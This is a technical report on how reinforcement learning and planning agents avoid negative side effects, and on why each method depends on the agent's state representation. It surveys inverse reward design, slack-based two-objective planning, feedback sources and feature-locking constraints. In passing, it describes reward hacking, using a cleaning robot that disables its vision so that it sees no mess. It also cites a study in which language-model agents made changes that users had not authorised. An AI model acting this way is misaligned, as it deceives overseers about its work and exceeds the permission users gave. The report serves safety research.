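# How reinforcement learning agents avoid side effects, and why each method depends on what the agent's state represents

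## Side effects and the agent's description of the world

A side effect is a change that an artificial agent causes in its environment beyond what its task requires, and it is negative when people mind it. In the best-known example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. If a vase of water stands in the quickest path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no weight. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), a survey of the field, gives the example of a self-driving car that minimises travel time and therefore drives through puddles at speed, splashing pedestrians. It also describes a real case in Florida, where a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and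 kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), the same three researchers ran experiments on a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box to its destination as fast as it can.

A drastic change is not a side effect if the task requires it. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues contrast an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette with one that can walk around a vase as it crosses a room. Amodei and colleagues add that an agent doesn't need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

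*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) defines negative side effects more narrowly, as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects" of an agent's actions. An effect can be unmodelled because the agent's reward doesn't account for the dirt, even though its description of the room includes the rug, or because the description leaves out the rug. A designer can fix an incomplete reward by adding a penalty, but an incomplete description needs a different remedy.

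Side effects also differ from failure at the task and from deliberate attack, both of which the 2020 survey sets aside. A robot that drops the box has failed, whereas one that delivers the box but ruins a rug on the way has succeeded and caused a side effect. The survey does allow for side effects that stop an agent from finishing, but most of the research concerns agents that finish. Side effects also differ from reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in how the designer measures the task itself. For example, the cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues might switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess.

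*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured success and side effects separately for 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, all with benign requests. The models made changes that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of the unauthorised activity. For those requests, the correct response was to ask a question, and the benchmark counts the goal as met by default. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

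### States, features and policies

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. When the agent takes action a in state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and R(s, a) is the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. Research on side effects draws on work with both reinforcement learning agents, which improve their policies from the rewards they receive as they act, and planning agents, which compute a policy from a transition model they already have.

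*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. Six features describe the robot's world. Its location and the tidiness of the laboratory each take one of five values. The other four are yes-or-no: whether mail is waiting, whether the robot has the mail, whether the user has asked for coffee, and whether the robot has coffee. A state that lists a value for every feature is called a factored state, and here there are 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 of them. To predict what happens as the robot keeps moving counterclockwise, a table over whole states needs 160,000 entries. A model that handles each feature separately needs only 66 numbers, because the move itself affects only the robot's location.

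An MDP assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next state:

Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Sₜ₋₁, …, S₀) = Pr(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ)

Boutilier and colleagues note that this is a property of the model, not of the system it describes. The office robot's model could satisfy it even if the robot scraped the laboratory door every time it passed, because none of the six features records the door's condition and the door does not affect any of them.

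### The box and the rug

The rest of this report uses its own simplified version of the box-pushing domain from Saisubramanian and colleagues. A robot has to push a box to a goal, and each push reduces its reward by 1. Route A takes 6 pushes, 2 of them over a rug, and each push over the rug does 5 units of harm. Route B takes 8 pushes and avoids the rug. The robot works in many rooms, and the rug is in a different place in each, so the robot can't tell where it is from position alone.

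An agent that counts only pushes takes Route A, which saves 2 pushes but does 10 units of harm. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how harm is weighed against pushes, since the robot's pushing time and the cost of cleaning a rug are measured in different units. If one unit of harm counts as w pushes, Route A is equivalent to 6 + 10w pushes and Route B to 8, so Route B is better whenever w is above 0.2.

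The agent's description of the world could include the rug through either of two features. One is the type of surface the box is on, which Saisubramanian and colleagues include in their states along with the agent's coordinates and whether it is pushing the box. This feature identifies the condition under which harm occurs. The other is whether the rug is clean, which records the harm afterwards. An agent that gets feedback from a person may need only the surface type, but an agent that compares the room before and after needs a feature that changes, such as cleanliness.

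The 2020 survey classifies side effects by seven properties, three of which matter here. The first is reversibility. Nobody can unbreak a vase, but a painter can cover marks on a wall, even if the robot that made them cannot. Similarly, a cleaner could restore the rug, but the box-pushing robot has no action that does so.

A side effect is avoidable if at least one policy completes the task with zero probability of causing it. Dirtying the rug is avoidable because Route B exists, but would be unavoidable if the rug covered the whole floor. The definition puts no limit on cost, so dirtying the rug would still count as avoidable if Route B took 800 pushes. Whether a side effect is avoidable also depends on which actions the agent has. The survey calls splashing unavoidable when every road to the destination has puddles. But in the driving simulation of Saisubramanian and colleagues, the car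 can always slow down, at a cost of 2 per move instead of 1, so it can avoid every splash.

Whether an agent can observe a change depends on its sensors and its state representation, the set of features it uses to tell situations apart. An agent can observe a change without recognising it as harmful. For example, a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall but have no information that anyone objects to scratches.

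### Why designers leave features out

Every feature that designers add to a model makes it harder to solve. Ten more yes-or-no features would take the office robot's model from 400 states to 409,600. Designers therefore often leave out whatever they judge irrelevant to the task. This is called state abstraction, and it uses a function that maps each true state to a coarser one. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the aim as grouping similar states without changing anything important about the underlying problem.

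The difficulty is that designers judge which details are important by the task. If a push costs 1 on any surface, surface type doesn't affect how quickly the box arrives, so a designer can reasonably leave it out. Once somebody cares about the rug, the same omission merges situations that need different actions. *Bad Habits* (2023) repeats an older observation that state abstraction can also be seen as state aliasing, in which different real situations look identical to the agent. Anand and Saisubramanian formally assume the usual outcome, that the agent's model contains all the information necessary for the task and lacks details unrelated to it.

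Nobody can list everything an action affects, so unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but Amodei and colleagues point out that there are many kinds of "vase", such as an electrical socket the robot might short out or a wall it might damage. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, which began as the puzzle of how to represent an action's effects in logic without also listing all the obvious things it leaves unchanged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, philosophers ask more broadly whether it is possible, even in principle, to limit the reasoning needed to derive an action's consequences.

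Users cannot be relied on to fill the gaps. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, observe that users often lack the time, patience or foresight to review every relevant feature, and may wrongly assume the agent has common sense. A user who always keeps the door closed because of a cat may not think to tell the agent to do the same. Some hazards appear only when a product reaches new homes. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and according to the survey, the problem emerged only after the product was deployed in Asia.

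### Four ways a description can fall short

The simplest flaw in a state representation is a missing feature. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a driving simulator that contains no emergency vehicles. A car trained there represents a road with an ambulance and the same road without one as the same state. Because its policy assigns actions to states, the car drives on in both cases, even though it should pull over for the ambulance. Further training in the simulator cannot teach it the difference. The box-pushing robot has the same problem if its state includes neither surface type nor the rug's cleanliness. Routes A and B then differ only in which squares they cross and how many pushes they take.

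A feature can also be present but too coarse. In one of Anand and Saisubramanian's test domains, breaking a vase on a carpet is a mild side effect with a penalty of 5, and breaking it on a hard surface is a severe one with a penalty of 10. A feature that records only whether the vase is broken doesn't distinguish the two. The rug example has the same problem if cleanliness is a yes-or-no feature. The first push over the rug changes the feature from clean to dirty, and the second leaves it unchanged despite doing another 5 units of harm.

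Even if the state includes every relevant feature, the transition model may be wrong about what an action leads to. Planners sometimes introduce this error deliberately to save computation, by using a reduced model that keeps only some of the possible outcomes of each action. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a pavement that has a 0.1 probability of sliding into the street when it moves fast and a 0.02 probability when it moves slowly. A model that keeps only the most likely outcome omits the slide at both speeds, so moving slowly no longer appears safer. If those probabilities apply to each move independently, the chance of at least one slide in ten moves is 65% at the fast speed and 18% at the slow speed. The robot pushing the box would have this fault if its state included the rug but its model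 predicted that the rug stays clean.

It is not always clear whether a failure comes from a coarse feature or a wrong transition model. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to run into obstacles stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The survey attributes this to the cars not knowing that edging forward startles birds, which is a gap in the transition model. One could equally blame the category "obstacle" for grouping gulls with bollards.

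The remaining problem is that an agent's sensors can miss facts its state has a feature for. The office robot's state has a feature for waiting mail, but the robot can tell whether there is any only when it is in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes miss it. Such cases are usually modeled as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the true state and can keep a probability for each state it might be in. Memory often helps, and *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two common ways to provide it. One gives the agent its last several observations together, and the other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. Memory can recover only facts that an earlier observation revealed, such as the presence of a rug that the box now hides from the camera.

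*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that penalties on an agent's impact are limited to simple settings such as grid worlds, because they require observable states and nobody can fully observe the open-ended environments in which advanced agents operate. That may be right, but better sensors would answer only part of the objection, because even a perfect camera image of the rug doesn't help an agent whose state has no feature for rugs.

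### Three families of methods and one claim about them

Policy update methods learn a penalty for side effects, often from human feedback, and recompute the agent's policy with the penalty included. Constrained optimisation looks for the policy with the highest task reward among those that change only the features a person has permitted. Baseline methods reduce the agent's reward according to how far the current state is from a reference state, such as the agent's starting state.

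Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that penalties on change may be very sensitive to how the environment is represented. The representation could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Saisubramanian and colleagues make the broader claim examined here, that all three families "rely heavily on the fidelity of agent's state representation". Fidelity means how well the representation's features capture what matters in the real environment, including things irrelevant to the task.

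## Learning what is harmful and updating the policy

Whether a change to a room counts as damage depends on the people who use it. One household wants its rug spotless, while another keeps an old rug by the door for muddy boots, but the robot's transition model is the same in both homes. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore include a parameter for the user's tolerance in their penalty for side effects. A designer cannot know this tolerance for every home, so the agent has to learn it.

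People seem willing to help agents learn which side effects to avoid. Saisubramanian's *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* describes a survey about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on walls and a self-driving car that gives a bumpy ride or brakes harshly, with 183 valid responses for each product. Respondents would tolerate mild to moderate side effects but wanted as few as possible. They were generally willing to give feedback and to accept a longer route. The survey measured only stated willingness, though, and fewer people might actually spend hours supervising an agent.

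The two main policy update methods use different evidence. Inverse reward design, from 2017, reinterprets the reward the designer has already written. The two-objective method, from 2020, collects feedback on the agent's actions after deployment.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, and it may be meaningless in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) totals each feature along a trajectory ξ and w holds the weights. They also assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

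P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃)

Here w̃ holds the written weights, w the intended weights, and M̃ is the training environment. The vector φ̃ gives the average feature totals of an agent that follows the written reward in M̃, and β expresses how good the person is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intention:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the agent sees the written reward. Z(w) sums exp(β wᵀφ̃) over every reward the designer could have written, each with its own φ̃. This sum corrects for intentions under which almost any written reward would have done well.

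Suppose the designer tests a robot only on dirt and grass, and it later meets lava. The lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every reward the designer could have written, so the intended weight on lava cancels out of the formula. The written reward doesn't penalize lava, but the robot has no evidence that the designer is indifferent to it.

That uncertainty changes nothing if the robot plans for the average, because maximising expected reward over many possible weights is the same as planning with their mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior distribution and choose the trajectory with the best worst case:

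ξ* = argmax over ξ of [ min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ) ]

Suppose that the box-pushing robot's state includes surface type, that its designer tested it only in bare rooms, and that the sampled weights for each push over a rug include 0 and −5. In the worst case, Route A scores −6 − 10 = −16 and Route B scores −8, so the robot goes round the rug. But if the test rooms had contained rugs and the written reward had sent the robot across them, φ̃ would have included those crossings, and they would have counted as evidence that the designer did not much mind them. The method is therefore better suited to situations missing from the tests than to harm that went unnoticed during them.

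*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with numbers, for an agent that infers rewards from demonstrations. The agent knows the reward of every tile in a grid except one, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the agent plans with the mean of what it has inferred, it cuts through the unknown tile, because that route has a value of 8.0 and going round has a value of 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of cutting through drops to 2.7, so the agent goes round.

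Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change which option has the best worst case. The same change makes no difference to an agent that maximises expected reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average feature totals from training worked best. They also got more robust results by taking the worst case separately at each step, because each sampled weight vector then has to give the worst case for only one kind of terrain.

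Their experiments used a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava. In the simplest condition, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. It reliably avoided lava when it used inverse reward design, but went straight through it when it took the reward literally. In a second condition, two sets of sensor features agreed in training but disagreed about lava in the test, where one sensor's readings for lava resembled those for the target. The robot went to the real target, on which both sensors agreed.

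The harder conditions had no lava feature, and each terrain produced a different distribution over 50 raw numbers. When the designer fitted a reward directly to 1,000 samples of those numbers, inverse reward design did about as well as in the simple conditions. When the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because the classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it "target". The robot could do without a named lava feature only if its inputs still distinguished lava from safe ground.

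The main objection to inverse reward design is that it scales badly. The normalising constant Z(w) covers every reward the designer might have written, and evaluating each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated Z(w), either with a finite sample of rewards or by treating the written reward as a set of demonstrations, but they acknowledged that planning remained a bottleneck. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and then combines them. This makes the designer's job easier, but the normalising constant is still intractable unless the set of possible rewards is small and finite.

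Two other limits apply even on a small grid. A risk-averse robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have liked, such as a pot of gold. A weighted sum of features can also express only some intentions. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no set of weights would represent the true reward well. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features specified in advance.

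### A limit on what the task may lose

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, leave the task reward as it is and add a second reward function for harm. An error in what the agent learns about harm then cannot corrupt its model of the task. The method, which the same researchers extended in 2022, has three steps:

1. The agent collects data on which actions cause harm, either from a person or by exploring.
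2. It fits a function R_N that predicts the penalty for any action in any state, including those it has no data on.
3. It computes the policy with the lowest predicted penalty among those that stay within the slack, δ, which is the most task reward it may give up.

The third step uses a lexicographic MDP, in which objectives have a strict order, much as the first letter of a word takes priority in a dictionary. The planner optimises the task first and reduces harm only among the options that remain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward function can represent strict priorities like these. Without slack, the second objective mostly just breaks ties. Slack relaxes the priority by a fixed amount, so the user only has to say how many extra pushes are acceptable, rather than decide how many pushes a clean rug is worth.

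To apply the slack, the planner restricts the actions available in each state:

A₂(s) = { a ∈ A : max over a′ of Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η }, where η = (1 − γ)δ

Q₁(s, a) is the expected task reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally for the task. The discount factor γ < 1 gives later rewards less weight. An agent that lost η at every step forever would lose η/(1 − γ) = δ in total, so the restriction keeps the total loss within the slack.

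The restriction is stricter than the slack because it budgets for a possible loss at every step. With γ = 0.95, the value in the experiments, a slack of 2 permits a loss of only 0.1 per decision. If the box-pushing robot commits to Route B at a single turn, it loses about 1.4 at that turn after discounting. Taken literally, the formula rules out that turn, even though the whole route is within the slack. Slack can also be awkward in learning algorithms. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a slack-based method by Skalse and colleagues requires very small slack values.

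Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids harm altogether:

1. Solve the task with all actions available and record the expected reward from the start, V.
2. Remove every action that can cause the side effect.
3. Solve the task again and record the new expected reward, V̂. If the agent can no longer complete the task, return an infinite slack, which means that the side effect is unavoidable.
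4. Otherwise, return δ = |V − V̂|.

In the box example, V is −6 and V̂ is −8, counting pushes without discounting, so the minimum slack is 2. A slack of 1 doesn't help, because no route takes 7 pushes. If Route B took 800 pushes, the algorithm would return a minimum slack of 794, and most users would choose a smaller slack and accept a dirty rug.

The algorithm returns the slack needed to avoid all harm, even when accepting a little harm would require less slack. The researchers describe an agent that could avoid all harm with a slack of half its optimal reward, or accept an expected penalty of 3 with a slack of a quarter. The algorithm chooses half. Their proof that the result is minimal assumes that the algorithm knows which actions cause harm. An agent that has learned this from feedback may remove the wrong actions and get the wrong slack.

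### What different kinds of feedback teach

The 2022 paper compares five sources of information about harm. In the table, k is a fixed penalty equal to the largest penalty in the problem.

| Source | What it requires of people | What the agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions in randomly chosen states | That penalty |
| Approval | A yes or no for the same kind of random choices | 0 for yes, k for no |
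| Corrections | Watching the agent work and naming a better action when it does something unacceptable | k for every action in that state except the correction |
| Demonstrations | A few complete runs of the task | k wherever the agent's own policy would have acted differently, 0 where it agrees |
| Exploration | Penalties specified in advance, usually in a simulator | The penalty it receives |

The reviewer who approves the agent's actions is either strict, rejecting every harmful action, or lenient, rejecting only severely harmful ones. To explore, the agent tries a random action with a probability set to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, and otherwise follows its original policy.

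Random queries are the most informative per answer but the least realistic, since few people could give an exact number for the harm of an isolated action. Corrections are easier to give but need constant supervision, and they can mislead the agent when a state has several acceptable actions, because the agent marks all but one as harmful. Demonstrations can lead the agent to penalize the wrong place. If a person demonstrates Route B, the robot's policy first differs from the demonstration where the two routes split, which may be on bare floor. The robot records a penalty there, and the demonstration never reaches the rug, where the damage happens.

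The researchers tested all five in two simulated domains, each with five 15×15 grids, and averaged the results over 100 trials of planning and execution. In the box-pushing domain, the penalty per push was 10 (severe) on one type of surface and 5 (mild) on another. In the driving domain, the penalty for driving fast through a puddle was 10 if a pedestrian was nearby and 5 otherwise. The agent generalised from its data with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

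Random queries and strict approval significantly reduced avoidable harm with 500 samples. Corrections needed less feedback because each one supplied an acceptable action. Lenient approval was less effective because it gave no information about mild harm. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but did not reliably reduce harm even as their number grew. Agents using the three exploration strategies performed similarly and learned to avoid harm in a reasonable number of episodes.

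The agent had few distinctions to learn. For box-pushing, the random forest used only whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surface types it was on, which gives six combinations. The three yes-or-no features in the driving domain give eight. The 500-sample result shows that feedback generalises well when a few features determine the harm and the agent has all of them. Results were worse when the researchers removed the decisive features.

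The rankings changed when harm was unavoidable. The slack algorithm returns infinity in that case, so the researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, about the most that avoidable problems had needed. Strict approval did worse than before, because it doesn't indicate which of two bad surfaces is less bad when the agent must cross one of them. Demonstrations did as well as the other methods. In a separate test on avoidable harm, the researchers varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the computed minimum. Harm tended to fall as the slack rose, while the task cost changed little.

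### Bias from where feedback is collected

Even accurate answers can mislead an agent if they all come from one part of the environment. Saisubramanian and colleagues mapped where each method gathered data in the driving domain, and found that random queries covered the grid widely while exploration stayed close to the agent's original route. This narrow coverage caused few problems because the states near that route are often the ones that matter for the task. It would cause more if the new policy took the agent somewhere it had never explored.

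A larger sample from the same place may not help. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In their analysis, a perfectly rational person who prefers trajectory ξ⁺ to ξ⁻ rules out all weights except those for which

wᵀ(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0

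where Φ totals each trajectory's features, with later ones discounted. If a room's only rug lies under its only window, no preference between routes in that room can show whether the person cares about the rug or the window. A second room with the rug elsewhere can. The researchers' algorithm therefore chooses informative environments first and questions second. It led to much better behaviour in new environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly.

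Larian and colleagues also found that, with only five queries, demonstrations narrowed down the reward more than comparisons, corrections or emergency stops did, though comparisons were the most informative type of feedback with unlimited data. Demonstrations did poorly in the 2022 experiments, but the method there used them differently. Larian and colleagues treat a demonstrated action as better than every alternative once its later consequences are included, so a detour at the fork can count as evidence about the rug further on. The 2022 method only penalises whatever the agent would have done at the fork.

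Corrections can also be ambiguous. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) give the example of a person pulling a robot arm away from a laptop. The pull also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. The researchers instead replay the same motion while the person moves objects around it, so that only the moved object can explain the correction. In one test, a laptop that the robot should avoid stood next to a harmless cup. No model learned from corrections to the arm that the laptop was the problem. One model learned this from edits to the scene, but it relied on hand-specified object types and attributes. The researchers generated the feedback themselves and have not yet run a user study.

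The best type of feedback varies by task. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six types in ten reinforcement learning environments. Descriptions of groups of similar states and actions generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked best in a swimming task.

Anand and Saisubramanian therefore let the agent choose both where to ask and in what format. The agent groups states with similar features and asks more questions in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format f with the highest score:

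ψ(f) / (V_f · C(f)) + √(log t / (n_f + ε))

ψ(f) is the probability that the person will answer in that format and C(f) is the effort it takes. V_f measures the mismatch between the feedback and the agent's predictions after it has retrained, so dividing by it favours formats the agent has learned well from. The second term grows with the number of rounds t and shrinks with n_f, the number of answers already received in that format, which encourages the agent to try neglected formats. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

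In four simulated domains, this approach reduced harm as well as or better than the alternatives. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing domain where harm was avoidable, but after corrections in a vase domain where some breakage was unavoidable. In a navigation domain, avoiding harm raised the average cost of reaching the goal from 36.1 to 49.2. An agent with perfect knowledge of the harm averaged 51.4, so most of the increase probably comes from the detours needed to avoid harm. The experiments assume that any feedback given is immediate and accurate, but real users can make mistakes or respond late.

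### Sharing blame between agents

Agents can together cause harm that none of them would cause alone. One warehouse robot carrying a large shelf through a narrow corridor causes no problem, but several at once block the way for human workers. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) extends the two-objective method to such cases. Each robot first plans for its own task. A central monitor then computes the penalty for their joint behaviour and divides it among them, and each robot replans with its share of the penalty as the second objective.

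The division depends on how much each robot could have reduced the harm:

bᵢ(s) = ½ [ R* + ε + R_N(s) − min R_N(s′) ]

Bᵢ(s) = R_N(s) · bᵢ(s) / Σⱼ bⱼ(s)

R_N(s) is the joint penalty in state s, R* is the largest possible joint penalty, and ε is a tiny constant. The minimum covers reachable states s′ that differ from s only in shared features that robot i controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Suppose R* and the joint penalty are both 10. One robot could have cut the penalty to 4 by carrying a smaller shelf, and the other could not have reduced it at all. Ignoring ε, b is 8 for the first robot and 5 for the second, so they receive 6.2 and 3.8 of the blame. The second robot still gets more than a third of the blame because R* is included in both robots' scores.

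In a test with two physical robots, 10.33% of the states they encountered were harmful, compared with 40.33% when each considered only its own task. The layout made some harm inevitable. In simulations with 100 agents, the same version of the method took from 5.7 minutes for underwater robots collecting samples to 288 minutes for robots in a shared kitchen.

The method divides blame for harm that somebody has already identified. The central monitor needs a model of the joint penalty, either built in or learned from people. The formula can compare only states that differ in recorded features. If the description of the warehouse left out shelf size, the monitor could not calculate what would have happened with a smaller shelf.

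### When the task should not come first

Because the method puts the task first, the agent will give up only a limited amount of task performance to avoid harm, however severe. With a slack of 1, the box-pushing robot can make only one extra push, so it takes Route A whether the crossing does 10 units of harm or 10,000. Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that this makes the two-objective method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects, and restrict it to harm that is undesirable but not catastrophic.

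For safety-critical harm, they suggest redesigning the reward, for example through inverse reward design. A new reward can degrade the agent's performance or introduce new risks, so the operator would probably have to suspend the system and test it exhaustively before redeploying it. This is easier to justify when lives are at stake, but many safety-critical systems operate in large, complex settings, where inverse reward design scales badly.

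Anand and Saisubramanian instead add the task reward and the learned penalty together with fixed weights. This removes the guaranteed limit on how much the task can suffer, so a large enough penalty can justify any detour. Neither version helps much if the rug covers the whole floor, because someone would have to move the rug. Until then, a robot using the two-objective method still delivers the box by the least harmful route within its slack, even if its owner would prefer that it stop and ask.

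## Forbidding changes that nobody has permitted

An owner can forbid the robot from dirtying the rug if they would rather it stop and ask. Constrained optimisation restricts the agent to policies that obey such bans. Under a penalty, the agent still does harm whenever the task gains more than the penalty takes away. In the box example, a penalty of 0.3 pushes per unit of harm is enough to make the robot take Route B. In a room where Route B takes 20 pushes, the robot crosses the rug under the same penalty. If Route B takes 800 pushes, the penalty must exceed 79.4 pushes per unit of harm to keep the robot off the rug. A ban keeps it off in all three rooms.

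A penalty that works is also hard to find by trial and error. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very large penalties. With a coefficient of 5, it kept its penalties low but never learned to earn any reward.

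Sometimes no penalty coefficient makes the agent choose the best plan its owner allows. Suppose three plans take 0, 6 and 10 pushes and do 10, 5 and 0 units of harm, and the owner will accept up to 5 units. The 6-push plan is the best one allowed. A penalised agent prefers it to the 0-push plan only if each unit of harm counts as more than 1.2 pushes, and to the 10-push plan only if each unit counts as less than 0.8. *Position* (2025) proves the same point with a continuous example, in which every coefficient except one borderline value either breaks the constraint or gives up far more of the objective than the constraint requires. *CSPO* (2026) adds that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically match a constraint exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity.

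Zhang and colleagues extend the ban to every feature the user hasn't mentioned. A user who says nothing about the rug may not mind dirt or may not have thought about it, and the agent can't tell which. If the box-pushing robot wrongly assumes that silence means refusal, it wastes 2 pushes, which it could avoid by asking. If it wrongly assumes permission, the damage may be permanent. This argument is weaker when a change is easy to undo and the detour is long. The researchers accept that the user may find a cautious plan needlessly inefficient, and most of their work is about which questions the agent should ask to find a better one.

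### Planning with locked and unknown features

Their 2018 paper describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead enter by an open door, move one of two boxes aside and open an inner door. It could also take an even longer route around all the boxes before opening the inner door. The user knows which boxes hold fragile objects, but the robot doesn't.

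The agent sorts the features of its state into three groups:

- **Free features** are ones it knows it may change, such as its own location and the switch.
- **Locked features** are ones it knows it must never change.
- **Unknown features** are ones nobody has told it about, here the carpet, the boxes and the doors.

The user considers every feature either free or locked. The agent may not know which, and it treats an unknown feature as locked until the user answers a question about it. The method assumes that the agent is never wrong about the features it has classified.

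The agent then plans with a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Its variables are occupancy measures: x(s, a) is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The program is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a, subject to

1. Σ x(s′, a′) over all a′ = γ Σ x(s, a) · T(s, a, s′) over all s and a, + 1 if s′ is the starting state, for every state s′
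2. x(s, a) = 0 for every action a in every state s where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value

The occupancy measures cannot be negative. Constraint 1 keeps the visits consistent with the transition model, so the agent can be in a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from another state. Constraint 2 forbids changes that nobody has permitted. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent divides x(s, a) by the total for all actions in that state, which gives the probability of choosing a. Zhang and colleagues call the result a safely-optimal policy, and the program always finds one if one exists.

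In the box example, the rug's cleanliness is an unknown feature. Every state with a dirty rug has an occupancy of zero, so Route A is impossible and the robot takes Route B, for a reward of −8. If the owner gives permission to dirty the rug, the robot takes Route A and saves 2 pushes. The calculation doesn't include the 10 units of harm, so nobody has to estimate what an object is worth, and the robot would make the same detour for an old doormat as for a priceless vase.

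Constraint 2 also forbids temporary changes. A robot that opens a locked door and closes it behind itself has still passed through a state in which the door was open. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest another category, revertible features, which the agent may change if it restores them by the end of the task. In one of their examples, closing the inner door takes the robot only one extra time step, so it gains more from asking about the carpet than from asking whether it can leave the door open.

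The guarantee covers only features in the state, and it assumes that the agent "knows the complete MDP model".

### Which features are worth asking about

Asking about every unknown feature would soon exhaust the user's patience. Zhang and colleagues therefore discard questions whose answers could never affect the plan. They define a dominating policy as one that is safely optimal for some possible division of the unknown features into free and locked. A relevant feature is an unknown feature that at least one dominating policy changes. The agent finds both together:

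1. It assumes that every unknown feature is free and computes the best policy. In the switch example, this policy crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
2. It locks a combination of the relevant features found so far and plans again. With the carpet locked, the robot moves a box and opens the inner door, so these two features join the list.
3. It repeats step 2 until it has covered every combination and no new features appear.

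The final list contains the carpet, two boxes and the inner door. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no best plan would change them, whatever the user allowed. The four relevant features have 16 combinations, but the agent can skip 11 because a policy it has already found covers them. For instance, the robot crosses the carpet under every combination that leaves the carpet free.

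In the worst case, this search grows exponentially with the number of relevant features. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, and forty have more than a trillion. Some layouts are much easier, and Zhang and colleagues describe two in which n relevant features require only n + 1 policies. The agent can also stop the search early without behaving less safely, because it uses the search only to choose what to ask. If the agent misses a relevant feature, it may ask a worse question, but it still follows only a policy that satisfies the ban.

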